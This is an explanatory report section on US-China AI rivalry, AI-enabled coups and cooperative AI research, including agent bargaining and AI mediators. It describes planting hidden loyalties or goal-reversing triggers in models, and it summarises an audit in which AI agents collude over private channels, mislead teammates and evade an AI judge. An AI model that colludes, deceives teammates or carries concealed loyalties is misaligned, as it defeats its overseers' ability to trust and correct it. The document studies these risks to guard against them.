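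Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models vary. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. A source in Reuters' report on cryptography research cited a gap of about 90 days. Most of the Chinese models that outsiders study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories now tend to keep their best models private, so the true gap may be smaller than it appears.

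Distillation also creates a conflict between the entente's two aims of keeping advanced AI with democracies and sharing its benefits widely. The more people can use a model, the more chances there are to copy it. Companies can watch for suspicious accounts, but they can't offer a model to the whole world without revealing answers that could be used to train a copy.

### How long a chip advantage lasts

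By rough arithmetic, having many more chips may give only a modest lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5 times a year, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 a year. A rival with the same methods but one-eleventh of the computing power is therefore about 11 months behind, because a factor of 11 is slightly less than a year's progress. If the rival's methods are also a year old, the gap is 33-fold, or about 16 months.

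| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Delay with the same methods | Delay with year-old methods |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 6 months | 11 months |
| One-eleventh | 11 months | 16 months |
| One-twenty-second | 14 months | 19 months |

One study cited by Anthropic estimates that if America tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Halving China's supply again would add only about three months to America's lead. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. On these assumptions, a two-year lead would require holding China to about one-sixtieth of America's computing power, even if China's methods were a year out of date.

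The calculation assumes that each country devotes a similar share of its chips to its best model and that progress is steady. Distillation would shorten the delays. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI development, which could let the country with more computing power pull further ahead. Faster progress could also reduce the number of months in a lead while making each month matter more.

### Whether denial strengthens rivals

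Denying a country foreign chips gives it a reason to make its own. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of ordinary chips are switching to domestic suppliers, partly as a hedge against new controls. It also cites a forecast that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Each sale gives Chinese chipmakers money and experience that might otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

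Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the controls and would have continued without them. The 50% forecast is compatible with Huawei's low output, because a large share of a market short of imports can still be a small number of chips. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment matter more, because China can't quickly replace machines that only a few foreign companies know how to build, however much it spends.

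The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI will fall within those years. If so, the controls are worthwhile even if they lead to a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If AI takes longer to transform military power, the controls will have secured a temporary lead but created a permanent competitor that Washington can no longer restrict.

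Denying China access to advanced chips and AI may also intensify the race. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quotes this as evidence of America's lead, but it also illustrates a security dilemma, in which the weaker side can feel threatened even by defensive work. Anthropic used the model to help repair software, and people in Beijing had to decide whether to believe that it would be used only for that.

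On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, which American officials also give as an aim of their own rules. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft appeared five weeks after the distillation accusations,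 but the timing alone doesn't show that it was retaliation.

Tegmark thinks the contest is a "suicide race" that both countries lose if either builds AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every task, because nobody knows how to control such a system. He wants both to adopt, out of self-interest, national safety standards that would allow useful AI tools but block systems that their makers can't show to be controllable. The two countries could then press other countries to do the same.

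Supporters of the entente take the same danger seriously but think a lead would allow time to deal with it. Anthropic points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good argument against letting the least careful laboratory be the first to develop advanced AI.

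But a national lead doesn't automatically give anyone time to be careful. If three American companies are a few weeks apart, the one that pauses for six months loses its place to the other two, even if every Chinese company is two years behind. American law would have to make all of them slow down together. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing, with government power to block unsafe models, would help. Without something like it, the companies would probably use the lead to compete with one another.

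### Limits on everyone

In *d/acc*, Buterin objects to Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to race ahead and then make China accept limits. He thinks it could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power, since both countries would hurry during the race and one would dominate afterwards. He thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, a military will probably be responsible, and that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Limits that bind only the losing side would leave that danger in place. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally, for example through the weekly chip signatures.

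Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating applies to this alternative too. Export controls already exist, and they need only the cooperation of the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Equal limits need China's consent and a reliable way to check that both countries comply, which engineers may take years to develop.

The two approaches are partly compatible. The coalition could keep its export controls for now and later offer China a deal centred on equal limits. If the deal restricted American data centres as strictly as Chinese ones, China would need less trust in the United States, which would be giving up some of its ability to break the deal. The United States would also lose part of its lead, so the coalition would need to commit itself before it was sure of winning.

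### Whether the leading democracies would stay democratic

Amodei ranks the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that naming AI companies is awkward for him. He calls democracies the immune system against autocracy, but warns that an immune system can turn on the body it protects. His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." This rule addresses the danger of imitation in Schmookler's parable.

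Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why that rule may be hard to keep. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who may refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is only 13%. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs five people, the chance rises to 90%.

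Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state, then order them to ignore a court or cancel an election. Second, a company executive or an engineer could secretly build loyalty to one person into a model that the army later uses. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, this hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next. Third, a few people could have sole use of models far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons, and use them before others could respond.

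They recommend safeguards aimed at each route:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with coups, and outside experts should check the models for hidden loyalties.
- Several independent groups should have access to the most capable models, and companies should tell them what the models can do and how the company is using its computing power.
- Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, and no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.
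- Legislatures and courts should have technical staff of their own to oversee the government's use of AI.

Amodei proposes some similar measures. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and have courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee those used abroad, possibly by giving a legal panel an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying bulk personal data from companies for domestic surveillance, and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies, so that no single government could easily take control of them all.

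These safeguards conflict with some measures that would protect a lead. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets quickly so that China can't steal them. But if only a few people may see how a model works, few can check it for hidden loyalties. Giving outside auditors supervised access would be a sensible compromise, since they could test a model without taking a copy. Every extra person with access would still add some risk of a leak.

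### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government showed how much control it already has over access to advanced models. On 11 June Amodei published his essay proposing that the government be able to block dangerous models, but only for four kinds of risk and with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The next day, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and told the company to suspend foreign users' access. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July.

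The department acted under existing export-control powers, which Congress created mainly to keep sensitive goods from foreign adversaries. People worried about powerful companies could see an elected government checking one of them, while people worried about powerful governments could see officials cutting off a company's product overnight without the limits that Amodei had proposed. The episode shows that the government can cut off a product quickly, but not whether it used that power well. Outsiders have had little information to help them judge later decisions either. In November the administration was refusing to release information about its voluntary system for testing new models, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

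The order also affected America's standing with its partners. That same month, the State Department expanded Pax Silica, its effort to build an American-led supply chain for AI and chips. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts saw improvised decisions about access to advanced models as one of two things undermining that effort. A hospital or bank in an allied country might reasonably prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep, even if it is slightly weaker than an American model that the US government can switch off.

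Legal limits on that power would make American AI a safer choice for allies. They would also make the offer to China more credible, because a promise that courts, legislatures and allied governments can enforce is harder for one leader to break. The coalition would have to agree to these limits before its lead became decisive, since whoever controlled the most powerful AI afterwards would have little reason to accept them.

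## AI that negotiates, mediates and commits

A coalition can offer its rival generous terms and still fail to make peace, because the rival doubts that the coalition will keep its word. Ordinary agreements fail for similar reasons, such as when people hide what they want, misread one another or cannot bind themselves to a promise. Researchers in cooperative AI hope to build machines that are better at avoiding these failures and that help people avoid them too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's aims.

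One definition of cooperation is agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. This counts only the welfare of the agents taking part, so members of a gang who work well together to rob banks are cooperating. By contrast, a cooperative actor in this report's sense doesn't attack or coerce outsiders. Making everyone better at cooperating might therefore help gangs as much as peaceful groups.

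### Skills that serve agreement and coercion

Understanding what another party needs helps a negotiator find a deal that both want, but it also helps a blackmailer choose the threat that will hurt most. When interests conflict, negotiators and con artists both need the communication skills to sound honest and notice when others are lying.

Commitment is the clearest case. Suppose country B would pay 40 in advance for goods that are worth 60 to it and cost country A 20 to supply. A would do better to keep the goods once it had the money, so B doesn't pay and the trade never happens. If A can hand the delivery over to an AI system that A can't overrule, B pays and each country gains 20.

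The same system makes threats credible. Suppose A could start a trade war in which A would lose 30 and B would lose 50, and A demands 40 for not starting it. B refuses, because A would lose 30 by going ahead and gain nothing. But if A has irrevocably ordered the system to start the trade war unless B pays, B does better to pay 40 than to lose 50. The payment only moves 40 from B to A. If B had already ordered a system of its own never to pay, the trade war would start and they would lose 80 between them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists incompatible commitments like these among the reasons even intelligent agents can end up in destructive conflicts.

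### Whether broad gains in skill do good

Dafoe and colleagues describe two downsides of cooperation besides coercive by-products. The first is that it can harm people outside the agreement. For example, reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and firms that cooperate on prices cheat their customers. The second is that cooperation often relies on punishment. A legal contract works because each party agrees in advance to a penalty for breaking it. Groups have also often learned to cooperate by competing with other groups, so it may be hard to train AI systems in cooperation without also training them in rivalry and coercion.

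Despite these downsides, the paper hypothesizes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually make people better off overall, and it gives three arguments for this.

Cooperation can harm outsiders more than it benefits those who cooperate. Suppose a few firms make a product for $8 a unit and sell 10 million units at $10. They agree to charge $12, and sales fall to 8 million. Their profit rises by $12 million, from $20 million to $32 million. Customers lose about $18 million, of which $16 million is the extra they pay for what they still buy and about $2 million is lost value from what they no longer buy. There is an argument that the benefits of cooperation should often exceed the harms, because cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate and only sometimes harms outsiders. This argument holds for cooperation that creates something new, such as trade or a vaccine,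 but fails for cooperation that mainly takes from others.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that coercive skills largely cancel out when everyone acquires them, as when two chess players train equally hard, while cooperative skills add up. They think even destructive abilities can cancel out through deterrence, and cite nuclear weapons as an example.

Gains in coercive power cancel out only if they are evenly spread. In the defence model, doubling both sides' arms leaves the odds of winning unchanged, but doubling only the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning from, for example, 40% to 57%. Nuclear deterrence likewise depends on both sides being able to retaliate.

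Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests what bargaining might look like when AI agents differ in skill. In the experiment, 69 Anthropic employees each got $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded with no further human involvement. In the market where goods were actually exchanged, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without exchanging the goods. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time.

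For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in those two markets, 11 preferred the deals they got from the weaker one. These were colleagues trading household goods, and driving a hard bargain isn't coercion. But it moves money from one person to another. Such gains should cancel out when both sides have equal skill, but here they didn't, and the people with worse deals had no reason to complain or to look for a better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) similarly found that, within one family of models, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. If better agents cost more, richer people and firms will tend to have them.

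The last argument is that, historically, large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones, as cells joined into animals, and tribes into cities and then states. But many states grew by conquest, which depends on cooperation among soldiers, and Schmookler's selection for power would also produce ever larger and better organised societies. The record shows that groups that cooperate internally tend to win, but not that they treat outsiders well.

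Dafoe still thinks the hypothesis is probably true. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he compares cooperation with trade. Trade can hurt a trader whose partners find someone better, but it eventually benefits almost everyone. The interviewer raises factory farming as a counterexample, since people became better at cooperating and animals, which can't negotiate, suffered as a result. Dafoe agrees that it might be a warning for humans. If AI systems become much better at cooperating with each other than with people, people could be left out as trading partners and decision makers.

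The arguments support helping everyone cooperate better where the skill is widely available and most of the gains come from creating value, but they give much less support to improving the skills of whoever can pay for the best agent.

### Choosing which skills to improve

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin proposed a more selective approach in the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (March 2022). They argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual use. The foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from a philanthropic fund, has since made this a funding principle. It wants skills that do good in a wide range of settings to advance faster than skills that also help with deception, manipulation or taking power from others.

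Dafoe and colleagues had suggested candidates including contracts that need several parties' consent, trusted mediators and reputation systems. Requiring consent works well in the example of countries A and B. If the AI system could act only on orders that both had approved, B would approve the delivery and refuse the trade war. But the requirement protects only people who are asked for their consent. The price-fixing firms would all sign a contract that their customers had no say in.

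Courts partly solve this problem by refusing to enforce agreements to fix prices. A contract that enforces itself through software would lack that check unless its designers built one in. Reputation systems have a similar weakness. They help people recognise trustworthy partners, as the accurate test did in the recognition model, but someone whose business harms others, such as a drug dealer, can earn an excellent reputation by never cheating customers.

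It is also unclear how to measure whether a skill does more good than harm. Clifton and Martin presented their work on definitions as early-stage. In its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation asks for definitions and measurements, and for rigorous arguments about whether such skills are desirable in AI systems at all.

### How AI agents treat each other

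This work is not urgent if advanced AI will learn to cooperate without special effort. Dafoe calls the extreme version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). On this view, AI systems will become so good at cooperating that they solve humanity's coordination problems as a by-product, so people need only make the systems safe.

Dafoe doubts this because people have advantages in dealing with one another that AI systems may lack. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, can often read each other's faces, and want a fairly narrow range of things. Most also prefer a safe settlement to a gamble. An AI that valued every unit of wealth equally would turn down a guaranteed 50 for a 60% chance of 100, where most people would take the 50. Its rivals might not know this, and although they could ask to inspect its internal workings,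 a negotiator has good reason to refuse. An inspection might also miss a hidden trigger that reverses the system's goals.

Early experiments supported this doubt. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in public goods games, where players can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone or keep their money and still benefit from what others contribute. Models trained to reason step by step contributed less, because they were better at working out that contributing nothing would earn them more.

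Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested what would lead models to cooperate. They had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against every combination of opponents. Without any added arrangement, all the models consistently defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The researchers then added one of four arrangements: playing the same partner repeatedly, seeing a new partner's record, letting a mediator choose one's move, or signing a contract.

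The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can work. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A player's payoffs then change like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

The contract changes a player's best choice from defecting to cooperating, whatever the partner does. A mediator can also get both players to cooperate, without any payments. It announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both let it decide, and defect on behalf of a player if only that player does. Letting the mediator decide is then never worse than deciding for oneself, and if both players do so, they get 2 each instead of the 1 each they would get by defecting.

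Contracts and mediators worked best with the AI agents. Cooperation in repeated play was much lower when partners kept changing, even though players could see each other's records, so reputation looks like the weakest of the three candidates, at least for these models. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. This competition increased cooperation under the four arrangements, the opposite of its effect on Schmookler's tribes. However, the experiment assumes that someone will enforce contracts, which the tribes lacked.

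Real bargaining is more complicated than these games. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models on 160 buying and selling tasks. They reached agreements easily, but seldom good ones, and only about 8% of deals by two leading models were both efficient and fair. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) helps explain why. Its agents could work out what the other side wanted but conceded it without asking for enough in return, so this understanding did not yet help them exploit others or serve their own interests. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix this, and agents that learn to use such knowledge could do either.

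### When agents cooperate too well

Some agents on a team can also collude against the others. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audited 19 language models for this behaviour. Teams of agents had to share out software jobs, hospital patient transfers or meeting times, and were told to maximise the whole team's score. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and measured how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have had, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if they fell short by less than their teammates.

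With the private channel and no encouragement to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint score, it rose in 15. Any rise counted, however small. If the channel made no difference and each result was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time, and at least 15 would about 1% of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that models will collude when told to, but this count alone is weak evidence that they do it unprompted. The researchers also note that they couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to talk.

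One unprompted private message shows how blurred the line is. An agent told its partner that it was taking a high-priority job that suited its skills, and suggested that they avoid duplicating each other's work. Most people would call that good teamwork in an office.

To detect collusion, an auditor has to compare what agents say with what they do. An AI judge scored conversations between pairs of agents, and its scores had little relation to the advantage the pairs gained. Some pairs planned to collude but then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

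Power within the team also mattered in the hospital task, where pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies were much more likely to achieve their aims than pairs of ordinary departments. Agents also succeeded by presenting bad choices to teammates as helpful, especially when the teammates couldn't easily check the claim. Auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

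Human institutions have long experience with collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) looks for AI versions of fines, audits and leniency for cartel members who confess. These measures are harder to apply to software because it may be unclear which agent started a scheme, and an owner can copy or alter an agent with a bad record. Leniency works on people because each conspirator fears that another will confess first, but that fear might be absent among copies of one model.

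### AI as the go-between

A mediator helps others to agree and has no stake in the result. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested it on people in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

In one AI mediation system, members of a group each write their opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the system revises it. In a study of 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Groups also became less divided with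 AI mediation, but not when they talked without a mediator. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population.

A 56% preference for the machine's statements is modest, and its speed may matter more, since it took seconds to write a statement that took a person several minutes. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), reports that the machine gave majority and minority opinions their fair weight in the first draft but gave the minority too much after the critiques. Some people would call that a flaw and others a useful protection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays a more basic objection, that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of discussion, so a machine built to maximise endorsement may be optimising for the wrong thing.

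People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, particularly if they already distrusted AI. Taking part also requires people to read, write and come back, which limits how many do. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but Project Deal suggests that people might not notice if their representative served them badly.

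Other researchers have tried AI mediators where people have something to gain or lose. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. Half of the pairs stopped once they had a deal. With the other half, an AI model then interviewed each side in confidence and suggested a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

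The timing helps because a buyer who needs the address by Friday will hide this while the price is open, since the seller could charge more. Once the two have agreed on a price, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Of 75 pairs who received a proposal, 65 accepted it. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, and the AI mostly added terms about payment, timing and transfer that people had forgotten. Participants who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

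Earlier software had much less success with this method. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of a system called Inspire, in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal went on to improve it. But in their own experiment, the pairs without AI had no follow-up conversation, so some of the extra satisfaction with AI may have come from the attention, or from hearing that the new terms would benefit both sides. Yang and Nyarko also told participants that they weren't competing with their partner for the bonus, a condition that seldom holds between enemies.

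Angry disputes are a harder test for AI mediators. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey. An AI played the buyer, and each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones did and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only weak evidence that they led to deals that were better for both sides. Professional mediators might have done better than the novices. The mediators could also see each side's stated priorities, which real disputants may withhold or lie about.

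A mediator that knows both sides' secrets would be a valuable target for spies. A side that controlled it or broke into it would learn the other's deadline, lowest price and worst fear, and could use that knowledge for coercion. The veto in Yang and Nyarko's design prevents the mediator from imposing a bad deal, but not from leaking secrets. Forethought, a research organisation, says in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet. It suggests starting with small matters, such as the office thermostat.

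### Which groups gain

These tools can strengthen any group whose members want to act together. Forethought expects them to help nations avoid wars, but warns that they could also serve price-fixers, crime rings and people plotting a coup. It notes that small groups with clear interests already find it easier to organise than large ones.

That difference gives some reason for hope, because cheaper coordination most helps large groups that could not organise before, and conquest and price-fixing usually have many more victims than organisers. In the price-fixing example, suppose the $18 million loss falls on 5 million customers, or $3.60 each, and that organising any group costs $10 a person. Five executives can organise for $50. The customers would need $50 million to avoid an $18 million loss, so they do nothing. If AI cuts the cost to $1 a person, the executives save $45, which hardly matters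 to them. The customers can now organise for $5 million, perhaps to back a new supplier or pay for a lawsuit. Each customer may still prefer to let the others pay, but a pledge that binds people only if enough of them sign would help.

This works only if the effort of organising is what holds a group back. Five executives can easily arrange to meet, but each worries that another will secretly undercut the agreed price or go to the police. Coup plotters fear betrayal too. A tool for making secret, self-enforcing promises would remove the main obstacle for both groups but do little for 5 million customers, who can organise in the open. Public tools for large groups are therefore much more likely to help peaceful majorities than confidential tools for small groups are. Confidentiality still has good uses, such as checking compliance with a treaty without exposing military secrets, so banning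 it would also hurt people who want to keep the peace.

The large groups also need access to the tools. Forethought expects businesses to adopt the tools first, because they can profit from them, and wealthy users to benefit most while computing is expensive. It expects governments, diplomats and whole societies to adopt them more slowly, and thinks public or charitable money may have to pay for the versions they need.

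Privacy is a harder problem for one of Forethought's proposals, software that introduces people who share a hope or a grievance. It would have helped the protesters who each stayed at home because they didn't know how many others would come. The software needs a record of what each person privately wants. If the police can search that record, they can find the organisers before the protest begins, but if nobody can search it, criminals can use the service to find accomplices. Forethought has not found a good way to resolve this.
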